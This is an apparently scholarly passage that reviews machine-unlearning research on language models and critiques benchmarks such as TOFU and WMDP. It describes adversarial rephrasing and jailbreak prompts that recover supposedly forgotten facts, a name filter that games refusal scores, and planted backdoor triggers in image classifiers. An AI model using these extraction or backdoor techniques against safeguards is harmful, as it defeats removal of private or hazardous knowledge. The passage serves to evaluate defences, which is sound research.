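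Many developers of language models are not in the forget-only position. A company that trained its own model may still have the data, in which case the theorem does not apply and the obstacle is the cost of using them. A company that has only the model can often substitute general text for the retained data, as experimenters do with WMDP. How much this helps depends on whether the substitute contains the information that determines how a retrained model would answer. In the example of the mathematical traces, encyclopaedia articles might keep the model fluent, but they would not show whether the company's other data supported a score of 50 per cent or 65. The experiments without retained data, described later, mostly test whether the model stays useful, which is easier to achieve than matching a retrained model.

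The bounds also apply only to data deletion. Output suppression has no retrained model to match, so the threshold argument does not rule out a method that uses only the model and a song's lyrics. For capability removal, Triantafillou and colleagues' definition provides a retrained reference only if somebody can identify which training documents belong to B, and safety staff have no such list.

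## Experiments that change the benchmark's questions and splits

TOFU supplies a complete forget set, the retained data and a retrained reference model, so a method tested on it has the information that forget-only deletion fails without. If the method passes TOFU's questions but fails slightly different ones about the same authors, missing data cannot explain the failure. Several groups have run such experiments, keeping the benchmark's material but changing the questions, the scoring or the choice of examples to forget.

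Much of the evidence in this field comes from a few benchmarks. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models. Of these, 82 per cent evaluated methods with separate sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep, and 31 per cent used TOFU or WMDP. Thaker and colleagues then altered the questions in ways that an ordinary user might, without trying to trick the model.

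### Questions that mix forgotten and retained content

Their simplest change puts two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. In their example, the retrained reference model, which sets the standard for a good answer, gives a made-up answer about the first author and correctly names the second.

They tried this on three methods. The first trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on forget questions. The second, ECO, leaves the weights alone. It uses a separate classifier to predict whether a prompt concerns the forget set, and if so, corrupts the prompt before the model processes it. The third is gradient ascent. The first two did well on retained questions asked alone, but their answers overlapped much less with the correct ones when the prompt also contained a forget question. They mostly refused the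 whole prompt, although in one example ECO answered both questions correctly, including the forget question. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both cases, but it scored lower than the other two on retained questions asked alone.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other benchmarks in a collection called BLUR. They ask what an unlearned model should do when a user asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but it contains a toxin that could be used as a weapon, so the question doesn't fit cleanly in either the forget set or the retain set. Most of BLUR's own questions are cruder and combine a forget question with an unrelated retain question.

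The scores below are the share of the original model's answer to the retained question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The SCRUB method trains a model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Method | Retained question alone | Same question, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter questions | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
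| | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | SCRUB | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| | SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| | SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The score falls by about half or more in every row, but the paired format probably causes some of the drop. Hu and colleagues give no paired score for the original model, which might also write less about each question when it has two to answer, and this measure penalises missing words. On WMDP, gradient ascent and NPO had already badly damaged the model before any pairing. Perplexity, which here measures how unlikely a text is under the original model, was about 1.4 for the original's answers to retained questions and about 100 for those of the two unlearned models. SCRUB's model was still fairly fluent, with a perplexity of 2.4, so the drop in its score from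 0.33 to 0.10 is the better evidence on WMDP.

### One wrong answer replaced

WMDP papers usually check for collateral damage with MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of a virus that appears often in WMDP's unlearning text. They dropped questions worded so that the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did better after the change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out.

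The model unlearned with RMU did far worse. Its accuracy fell by 28 per cent over all subjects and by nearly 30 per cent in college biology, to a level that Thaker and colleagues call near-random. These falls appear to be in percentage points, since RMU's overall accuracy was about 57 per cent before the change and guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. A variant of RMU with adversarial training added for robustness fell below chance in every category they examined.

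BLUR repeats the experiment with terms drawn at random from a long list, and the effect is smaller. RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent. SCRUB rose from 59.6 to 60.2, and NPO with a penalty for drifting on retained text rose from 57.6 to 59.5.

The difference may come from how the methods work. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget text, and apparently one word typical of that text can trigger the scrambling for a whole question. NPO makes forget text less probable, so the model becomes even less likely to choose a forget term as a wrong answer. RMU could severely degrade the answer to a biology student's question that happens to mention a virus, and this damage would not show up in the ordinary MMLU score.

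### How a method can fit the test

A method can succeed by recognising the questions if they are known in advance. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of any author in the forget set and returns a fixed refusal if it finds one. It let through every question it should have and refused every forget question on the two smaller splits. On the largest split it refused 99.7 per cent, missing one pair that contained only a surname. The filter works because nearly every TOFU pair contains the author's full name, whereas a real person might be mentioned by a nickname, job title or description.

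A filter that searches text for names can get nearly perfect refusal and retention scores without unlearning anything, so another method's high scores on those measures are weak evidence that it removed anything. The filter still fails TOFU's goal of behaving like the retrained model, which would guess rather than refuse.

ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" to distinguish WMDP's hazardous questions from questions on retained subjects. The testing software puts a phrase naming the subject before every question, and many of the retained subjects had "college" in their names while the hazardous ones did not. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier sorted only 37 per cent of questions correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

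They also trained their own classifier, first on WMDP's research papers and code. It was no better than chance at spotting WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which look nothing like papers. When it was trained on half of the test questions instead, it did well on the other half. With that version, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7 per cent to 31.7, close to the 31.2 under RMU, and its accuracy on college virology stayed at 49.4, compared with 25.9 under RMU. RMU did clearly better on cybersecurity. The classifier needed to see the test's format in training, and a developer cannot count on knowing what format real users' questions will take.

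Methods that change the weights can also overfit. Thaker and colleagues found two papers that reported success on the questions used for training, although that benchmark provides a separate test set. Researchers have more reason to train on the test questions when a benchmark names a topic but supplies no forget data, because those questions are then the most precise description of what the model should forget.

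### Other ways to score the same questions

Changing how a test is scored can matter as much as rewording its questions. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so each question gets one answer. Chatbots often pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose an unlearned model gives a patient's diagnosis in 5 per cent of random answers. Greedy decoding may never produce it, but someone who asks 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues report in *Leak@k* that almost all existing methods leak in this way, including ones that look successful under greedy decoding.

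A similar problem affects multiple-choice tests, which usually record only the letter the model picks. The Infobae news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) covers a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. For 23 publicly available unlearned models whose scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions had dropped towards chance, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer option. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. A right answer can rank first merely because it is well phrased, so a model that never learned the subject would be a useful comparison. The study also did not test whether any of the models could help with an attack.

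Their explanation fits the experiments with replaced answers. In the methods that score best on the standard test, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, and the resulting noise disrupts the model's choice of answer. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the final layer.

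### Adversarial questions

Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested what happens when someone actively tries to extract the answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on all of TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO penalises the forget answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

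A second model then rewrote the 40 questions of the 1 per cent split in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical framings, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any response above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Model | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
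| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Each row covers 320 responses, from 40 questions each asked in eight styles. The model leaked in 280 of them before unlearning and in 233 after NPO, so NPO prevented only about a sixth of the leaks. The paper's abstract reports forget quality above 0.91 alongside leak rates of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent, but the 84.3 per cent is for RMU, whose forget quality was lower. The three methods above 0.91 leaked in 73 to 75 per cent of responses.

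TOFU's test can miss large differences with only 40 questions. However, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored at least 0.94 on the 400 questions of the 10 per cent split, so a small sample is unlikely to explain their good scores. Gupta and colleagues did not run the attacks on the larger splits, which would have taken much more computation.

The leak rates are less reliable than they look, partly because they come from one small model and questions about two invented authors. The threshold of 0.2 is also low. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, without seeing the automatic scores, and reached the same verdict as the scoring model on seven. One disagreement was a correct disclosure that scored 0.19. In another, the model got both parents' occupations wrong and still scored 0.74, so a stricter threshold would not have caught the error. The scoring model's results correlate closely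 with word overlap (0.92), but this is limited reassurance because a wrong answer can share most of its wording with the right one. Each revision of a failed attack also gives the scoring model another chance to err. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless responses as leaks, five attempts would produce at least one false leak 41 per cent of the time.

I would worry more about the missing comparison with a retrained reference.

 

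Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a model that never trained on the two authors, and such a model would sometimes guess right. Their main example of a recovered fact is that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another response counted as a leak gave the same author's gender. Without a leak rate for the untrained model, nobody can tell how much of the 73 per cent comes from memory and how much from guessing.

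Some answers are too specific to guess, though. The models unlearned with NPO and AltPO each reproduced a full sentence about an author's work word for word, so a model can have a forget quality above 0.9 and still retain memorised text.

It is also unclear how much the leaks depended on tricking the model. The plainest of the eight styles asked for a full factual answer and produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases, about as many as role-play. Forget quality is computed from the probabilities of prepared answers, not from what the model writes, so part of the gap may come from the change of measure. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages and asked them plainly, only 2.95 per cent of responses counted as leaks. But for that test they measured word overlap, with a different threshold, and a correct answer in Arabic would share few words with an English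 reference.

### Which examples to forget

The difficulty of unlearning also depends on which examples go into the forget set. Researchers often pick them at random, but most photographs in a large collection have memorisation scores near zero, so a method that does almost nothing can look successful.

Two papers from 2024, mainly on image models, chose the forget set more deliberately. *Challenging Forgets*, by Chongyu Fan and others, searched for the forget set that was hardest to unlearn. Its procedure unlearns a candidate set, checks how much influence remains, and adjusts the choice of examples to make the task harder. *What Makes Unlearning Hard and What to Do About It*, by Kairan Zhao and others, compared forget sets that differed in how strongly the model had memorised them and how closely they resembled the retained data in the model's internal representations. Strong memorisation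 and close resemblance both made unlearning harder, and the paper found weaknesses in leading methods that tests with random forget sets had not revealed.

By these two criteria, TOFU is hard in that a model can know an invented author's birthplace only by memorising it, but easy in that the authors have little to do with one another. Dangerous knowledge in a real model may be the reverse, with few sentences memorised and much overlap with ordinary science, so a good result on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove such knowledge.

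The size of the forget set also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues tested a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts examples with wrong answers in the prompt. Its forget quality fell from 0.405 with 40 questions to 0.006 with 400, partly because a test with more questions is better at detecting differences.

### Testing the metrics

To help decide which metrics to trust when they disagree, Dorna and colleagues tested twelve on TOFU's 10 per cent split, using a model with one billion weights. They trained 30 versions of the model with the forget-set facts, presented in various formats, and 30 without. They then estimated each metric's faithfulness, meaning how often a model trained with the facts scores higher than one trained without them. A faithfulness of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

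None of the 60 models had been through unlearning, so a metric could pass that test and still miss knowledge that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. Dorna and colleagues therefore also took about 400 unlearned models, kept those that seemed to have forgotten and were still useful, and altered them in two ways. One was quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantisation adds no knowledge, so a metric scores lower if the knowledge it measures rises afterwards.

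The other was further training on the forget set, which the retrained reference also received. If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the metric is rated 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The unlearned model has then relearned faster than a model that never saw the material, which suggests that the metric missed something.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Further training |
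|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap after an adversarial prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, from the model's loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which performed best overall, measures how little of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, was the best at distinguishing models that know the facts from models that don't, but it was among the worst after further training. This is roughly what one would expect if some models with excellent forget quality still held the facts. Adding an adversarial prompt to the word-overlap test made little difference, so harder questions do not necessarily make a better metric.

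How methods compare also depends on the scoring. On the same split, Dorna and colleagues gave NPO 0.15 overall and SimNPO 0.53, because a very low privacy score pulled down NPO's average. Gupta and colleagues, who used a larger model and scored only forget quality, gave NPO 0.942 and SimNPO 0.984. From these results, a developer could reasonably conclude either that SimNPO is much better or that the two are nearly equal.

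### What clean benchmarks can still establish

The case for keeping clean benchmarks is fairly strong. To meet a real request, a developer must find the forget set, change the model, preserve everything else and resist attack. If all of these varied at once, researchers could not tell which step caused a failure. TOFU isolates the change to the model and also allows comparison with a retrained reference. The studies above are weakest where they lack a suitable comparison, as with BLUR's paired scores and the adversarial leak rates.

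Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, criticise tests that claim to recover knowledge because they often add information to the model, which makes it hard to separate what the model already knew from what the test supplied. A milder version of this problem appears in one response that Gupta and colleagues counted as a partial leak. The question mentioned the author's identity and asked how it had influenced his work, and the model answered that he often wrote about identity.

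This defence casts doubt on the exact leak rates and the size of BLUR's drops. It does little to explain the experiment with replaced answers, because the original model's performance did not drop on the same altered questions, while two teams with overlapping membership found that RMU's did. It also doesn't answer the objection that the name filter raises to TOFU's forgetting score, or explain the sentences reproduced word for word, which guessing could not plausibly produce.

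All of these experiments used small models, mostly of one to eight billion weights, so the percentages may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy. At any size, though, passing a fixed set of questions does not show that a model will pass others. Failing a clean benchmark is more informative than passing it, because a method that cannot remove two invented authors when it has every relevant example, all the retained data and a retrained model to compare with is unlikely to do better when some of these are missing.

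## Experiments with incomplete, noisy or missing data

Tests that reword a benchmark's questions still give the unlearning method complete data. A developer handling a real removal request may have only fragments of the text, a sample of the harmful documents, or just a name. Several groups have simulated this by corrupting or withholding benchmark data. Some found almost no difference, while others found that unlearning failed.

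### Damaged forget text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, damaged the forget set in three ways and left the retain set unchanged. In one version they masked random tokens in every document, 30 per cent of them by default. In another they had the model rewrite each document in its own words. In the third the model rewrote the documents with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise text from its own model. A developer who uses a commercial model to write forget text may get watermarked text without asking for it.

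The table gives the results for RMU on WMDP's biosecurity questions, with Zephyr-7B-beta, a model of about seven billion weights. KGW and SynthID are watermarking schemes. Lower accuracy on the hazardous questions counts as better unlearning, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Forget text | Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original | 32.3% | 56.9% |
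| 30 per cent masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten, KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Rewritten, SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% |

Damage to the forget text had little effect on forgetting. NPO gave a similar result on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where the score for reproducing the novels fell from 99.8 to 0.12 or less with every version of the text. But heavier damage did weaken forgetting, which got noticeably worse on WMDP once more than about 30 per cent of the text was masked. With the strongest KGW watermark, which reduced the text to broken English, accuracy on the hazardous questions after RMU was 37.6 per cent.

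To explain this tolerance, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to identify the words in the forget text most important to biosecurity. Rewriting preserved 94.5 per cent of these words, the KGW watermark 92.3 per cent and masking 89.4 per cent. Randomly masking 30 per cent of the text should leave only about 70 per cent of them, so perhaps a repeated word counts as preserved if one copy survives. Training with RMU on these words alone produced about as much forgetting as training on whole documents.

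Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning follows "deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns". Their own result seems to suggest the opposite, because a list of extracted words keeps a document's vocabulary but loses most of its meaning. Dependence on vocabulary would also fit the earlier experiment in which one virus name among the answer options disrupted a model unlearned with RMU.

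The tests also damaged the data in ways that are fairly easy to handle. Random masking affects all documents alike, so every subject in the forget set is still represented, and rewriting a document requires having the original. The experiments do not simulate a developer who has overlooked half of the relevant subjects.

### A small part of the forget set

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, removed whole documents from the data. A coreset is a small subset that gives similar results to the full dataset. Using a subset was already common. For example, the original RMU experiments used only the first 600 of the about 25,000 articles that WMDP supplies.

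RMU with the full forget set reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 64.7 to 30.5 per cent. With a random 5 per cent of the forget set, it reduced accuracy to 28.0 per cent on average over five samples, and MMLU accuracy was within a point of the full-set result. NPO also worked about as well with 5 per cent of the forget set as with all of it, and for RMU 1 per cent was enough. Three selection methods more elaborate than random sampling gave little or no advantage over it.

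The small subsets worked only with more passes over the data. RMU normally makes one pass over the forget set, but with 1 per cent of the data it needed more than 70. Seventy passes over 1 per cent equal 0.7 of a pass over the full set, so the total amount of training is similar, and the method can apparently do without variety in the text.

Pal and colleagues also trace the effect to keywords. They had OpenAI's o1 model extract the words most relevant to biosecurity from each subset, then ran RMU on those words for 300 passes. This produced most, but not all, of the forgetting.

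In the sample outputs, the unlearned models produced strings of symbols and broken words when given the opening of a passage about bacteria in urine samples or about viruses that deliver vaccines. This happened whether unlearning used the full forget set or 5 per cent of it. Both passages are ordinary medicine, but the main score counts only wrong answers to hazardous questions, so a model can score well by producing gibberish whenever a prompt contains biological vocabulary.

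Unlearning from a small forget set may also be less durable. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO on 600 unrelated examples, either school mathematics problems or news articles. In some cases, the models unlearned from a small subset recovered the hazardous answers faster and further than those unlearned from the full set. Adversarial prompts affected both about equally. With RMU, they raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 20.7 points for the 5 per cent subset and 21.8 points for the full set.

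Pal and colleagues suspect that the coreset effect comes from redundancy among the forget documents. If the documents overlap heavily, a few of them can represent the rest. The effect might be considerably smaller for documents with less in common. Their study and that of Wang and colleagues share two researchers, a model and both benchmarks, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The coreset effect is welcome for some requests but not for others. In the earlier nerve agent example, a method that generalises from a few documents to all 300 does what the safety staff want, but it removes too much if the request is to delete only those few.

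### When only some of the harmful examples are known

A developer may find after training that someone has tampered with the data, and may be able to identify only part of what they changed. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define corrective unlearning as removing the harmful effect of all the tampered examples when the method receives only some of them. The fraction found is usually written γ (gamma), though their paper calls it α:

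γ = harmful examples found ÷ all harmful examples

Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 poisoned examples and the developer has found 100 of them, so γ is 0.1. Retraining from scratch without those 100 still trains the model on the other 900, so the retrained model is likely to have the same fault. An unlearning method that matched this model perfectly would achieve exact data deletion but would likely leave the fault in place. The right standard is a model trained without any of the 1,000. The developer cannot build that model without finding the other 900, but researchers can because they planted the examples themselves.

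Goel and colleagues planted two kinds of fault in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, they poisoned 500 pictures by adding a patch of about three white pixels to a corner and giving them all the same label. The classifier tends to give that label to any picture with the patch, a hidden fault known as a backdoor. In a separate experiment, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 per cent of the altered pictures and measured how often the resulting classifier correctly labelled new pictures of the affected kind.

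For the backdoor, retraining did not help until the developer had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned pictures. Even a hundred or so undetected ones among 50,000 were enough to keep the backdoor working. For the mislabelled cats and dogs, the results of retraining improved steadily as γ rose. The two cases probably differ because no clean picture contains the patch, so nothing in the remaining data contradicts the false rule, whereas correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the mislabelled ones.

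One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when given only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures (10 per cent). It estimates how much each weight matters for the known harmful examples and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the harmful ones. Accuracy on unaffected pictures fell by about 9 percentage points. SSD had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended unusually strongly on a few weights, while the confusion was spread more evenly, so there was no small group of weights to shrink.

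These results assume that the known examples are a random sample of the harmful ones and that none of them is harmless. A developer who inspects a random part of the data might satisfy the first condition. But if an attacker used several triggers and the developer noticed only one, the known examples would contain none of the others.

### Writing a forget set from scratch

Sometimes the developer has no forget documents, only the name of a subject. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) generates a forget set from that name. An outside language model divides the subject into subfields, writes summaries and expands them into textbook chapters. The paper reports results as good as or better than those from expert-collected data.

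Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, argue that a forget set written by an outside model will include things the target model never learned and omit things it did learn. Their system, BiForget, has the target model write the forget set itself. The model first lists topics within the subject, then writes about them until new text adds little variety. BiForget also uses jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. In addition, it looks for questions and answers to which the model gives unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation.

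Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of generated text with WMDP's official forget set. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 71.1 per cent of the hazardous biology questions correctly before unlearning. ELM and OBLIVIATE are two other unlearning methods.

| Method | Official forget set | Textbook text | BiForget text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4% | 33.0% | 26.5% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 60.2% | 29.3% |
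| OBLIVIATE | 32.1% | 59.2% | 24.4% |

BiForget did best with every method, whereas the textbook text worked reasonably well only with RMU. Even with RMU, the textbook text cut MMLU accuracy from 63.8 to 45.0 per cent, compared with 62.7 under BiForget. These results are hard to reconcile with the favourable ones in the paper that introduced the textbook approach. The choice of model and settings may explain the difference, and each team's results favoured its own system.

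Xu and colleagues also tested RMU with a synthetic set based on keywords, and the model's accuracy on hazardous biology stayed almost unchanged at 70.4 per cent. Using relevant keywords therefore doesn't guarantee successful unlearning. However, Pal and colleagues trained on their keywords for 300 passes, so the training schedule may matter as much as the words.

On cybersecurity, the official forget set beat BiForget with all three methods. The model had answered only 47.2 per cent of those questions correctly before unlearning, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it knew too little to write good forget text. The text it wrote also seems to have missed some of what it did know, because it still answered 33.9 per cent correctly after ELM with BiForget's text, compared with 27.1 per cent after ELM with the official text.

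BiForget can also paraphrase a specific statement. On TOFU's 1 per cent split, adding paraphrases raised OBLIVIATE's forget quality from 0.08 to 0.92, but NPO's only from 0.27 to 0.33.

Generated text suits output suppression and capability removal better than data deletion. A model may write an accurate account of a patient's illness without indicating which training documents the account came from. For dangerous subjects, Xu and colleagues' approach also requires the developer to produce and store hazardous text.

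### Unlearning without a forget set

A company that receives a deletion request usually has to keep the person's data until it has finished unlearning, which may take months if it handles requests in batches. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a method meant to let the company delete the data immediately. RELOAD uses a total saved at the end of training.

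For each weight, the gradient shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's loss. If the loss is a sum over examples, so is the gradient, and therefore

gradient on F = gradient on D − gradient on R

where D is all the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set. Suppose that for one weight the saved gradient on D is 2. The company deletes F, computes the gradient on R and gets 5. The gradient on F must have been −3, and the company can calculate this without having the deleted examples.

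The saved total is valid only for the weights at which the company computed it, so RELOAD can take just one step of gradient ascent. It then resets the weights that seem most closely fitted to the deleted data and trains on the retain set until the model stops improving. Newatia and colleagues tested this by deleting a random tenth of the training pictures in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. RELOAD's accuracy on the deleted pictures differed from a retrained model's by 0.3 percentage points. The gap was 18.8 points for gradient ascent, which used the deleted pictures.

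That is a strong result for data deletion, but RELOAD has what forget-only methods lack: the retained data and a total stored in advance.

Companies seldom have these resources for a large language model, so RELOAD's version for language models starts with prompts such as "Who is Harry Potter?" and collects the model's answers. An outside model, Claude 3.5 Haiku in the experiments, turns those answers into prompts that draw out more knowledge. RELOAD then applies gradient ascent to the resulting text, which is in effect a generated forget set. The company must also keep a record of what it is trying to remove, which Newatia and colleagues acknowledge gives weaker privacy.

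On TOFU's 1 per cent split, this version reached a forget quality of 0.40 and improved the model's utility. On the 5 and 10 per cent splits, it still made the model forget but could not restore its utility afterwards. Newatia and colleagues could use at most 195 retained examples, fewer than the 200 and 400 questions in those splits, and they suspect the method needs at least as many retained examples as prompts.

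Newatia and colleagues also tested corrective unlearning on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. RELOAD largely removed the backdoor even with only ten of them identified (γ = 0.1). On CIFAR-100, a slower method called Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD. Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher poor at corrective unlearning, so rankings at low γ seem to vary between studies.

None of these approaches works from a request alone:

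| Approach | What it avoids | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook generation | Documents to forget | The subject's name, an outside model to write the text, and usually retained text |
| BiForget | Documents to forget and an outside writer | A target model that knows the subject and will write about it, prompt templates, and usually retained text |
| RELOAD for classifiers | The deleted examples | The retain set and a gradient saved at the end of training |
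| RELOAD for language models | The deleted examples, the saved gradient and most of the retain set | Prompts about the target, an outside model and a sample of retained text |

### Withholding the retained data

The RWKU benchmark provides only the name of the person to be forgotten, with no forget set or retain set. It covers 200 famous people, according to *SHRED* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to unlearn without a retain set. *RWKU* (2024) reports an average of about 16 fill-in-the-blank items, 14 questions and 35 adversarial prompts per person. Further questions about related subjects test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

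Researchers often supply the data that RWKU leaves out. The benchmark itself includes prompts that tell the model it knows a person very well and ask it for a short biography, which serves as a forget text. *RepSelect* (2026) uses 801 passages about ten of the people in RWKU as its forget set and 658 passages about ten others as its retain set. *GONE* (2026) uses up to 5,000 prompts and responses as its forget set and draws 3,000 retained examples from RWKU's own tests of general ability. If any of those examples were also used for scoring, its utility score could partly reflect training on the test. A result on RWKU is therefore evidence about unlearning without data only if the experiment withheld the data.

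Xu and colleagues ran each method twice on MUSE's Harry Potter task, once with the novels alone and once with an added penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

| Model | Reproducing the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, no retained text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with retained text | 11.2 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
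| NPO, no retained text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with retained text | 11.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 |

Both methods destroyed the model when they were used without retained text. Adding retained text brought the scores on the novels closer to the reference, but the model still lost most of its ability on retained text. NPO worked much better for Wang and colleagues on the same benchmark, where the score on retained text fell only from 66.9 to 57.2. They used the ordinary training loss on retained text instead of a penalty for changed predictions. Other settings probably differed too, but having retained data is evidently not enough to preserve the model's abilities.

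A method can also limit the damage by giving the model a definite target for each forgotten example. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) does this for image classifiers with a method called AMUN. It finds a slightly altered version of each picture to be forgotten that the model misclassifies, then fine-tunes the model on the altered picture with that wrong label. Because the model already gave the altered picture that label, the change in its predictions stays close to the forgotten picture. He reports that AMUN works without retained data. After it unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-10, strong membership-inference attacks did no better than guessing.

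This case is favourable to AMUN because retraining without a random tenth of the pictures would leave most of the classifier's answers unchanged, so the method mainly needs to lower the model's confidence. It is much less clear what nearby wrong answer would make a language model forget a novel and leave its other abilities intact.

### Why some studies find tolerance and others failure

The choice of metric alone can reverse a conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, the damaged forget sets performed as well as the original on measures of memorisation, but MUSE's privacy score supports a different conclusion. A score of zero matches the retrained reference, and a large negative score means a membership-inference attack can still detect that the novels were in the training data. The usual acceptable range is −5 to 5.

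The privacy score rose from −57.5 before unlearning to −42.1 after unlearning with the original text, which closed 15.4 points of the gap. With rewritten text it rose only to −53.4, a gain of 4.1 points, so rewriting the forget set lost about three quarters of the small improvement. Every version failed the privacy test by a wide margin, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as strong suppression of privacy leakage. They give a single figure for each version, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, only the measure changed, not the model, method or data. Unlearning with rewritten text could reasonably satisfy a publisher who wants outputs suppressed, but not a patient who asks for data deletion.

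The goal also matters because it determines whether random answers count as success, and disrupting an ability from a few examples is easier than restoring correct behaviour from them. On WMDP, a model that guesses at random gets an almost perfect forgetting score, whereas corrective unlearning requires the model to give the right answer. Bad Teacher, which trains a model to copy an untrained network's outputs on the known harmful examples, did poorly in both of Goel and colleagues' main experiments because random answers do not repair a classifier.

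Results can depend on the data even when the goal and metric are the same. Goel and colleagues scored the backdoor and the cats and dogs cases the same way, but SSD removed the backdoor at γ = 0.1 and had no effect in the cats and dogs case at any γ. The backdoor depended on a few weights and one visible pattern, and WMDP's forget documents share a specialised vocabulary, so in both cases a small sample contains the feature that a method needs to target. A small sample is much less useful when the harm has no such common feature.

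The same redundancy makes deleting data a less effective way to remove an ability. If 100 poisoned pictures are nearly interchangeable with the other 900, a method like SSD can use the 100 to disrupt the whole backdoor, but a model retrained without them will learn the backdoor from the rest. The coreset finding is therefore compatible with the failure of retraining at low γ. Pal and colleagues measured whether a method's effect spreads beyond the examples it receives, while retraining is meant to preserve the influence of all the other data.

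A researcher could test this directly with TOFU by giving a method ten of the twenty questions about each author to be forgotten and comparing the resulting model with two retrained models, one trained without those ten questions and the other without any of the twenty. A method suited to data deletion should come close to the first, and one suited to removing all knowledge of the authors should come close to the second.

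## From a removal request to a forget set: songs and books

A music publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing a song will send the company the title and probably the lyrics. An unlearning method needs a list of passages to train on, so someone has to choose them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls this step forget-set curation and introduces a benchmark, CleanSlate, to test it. CleanSlate starts with the removal request, whereas the experiments with damaged or partial data mostly started with a complete forget set and took something away.

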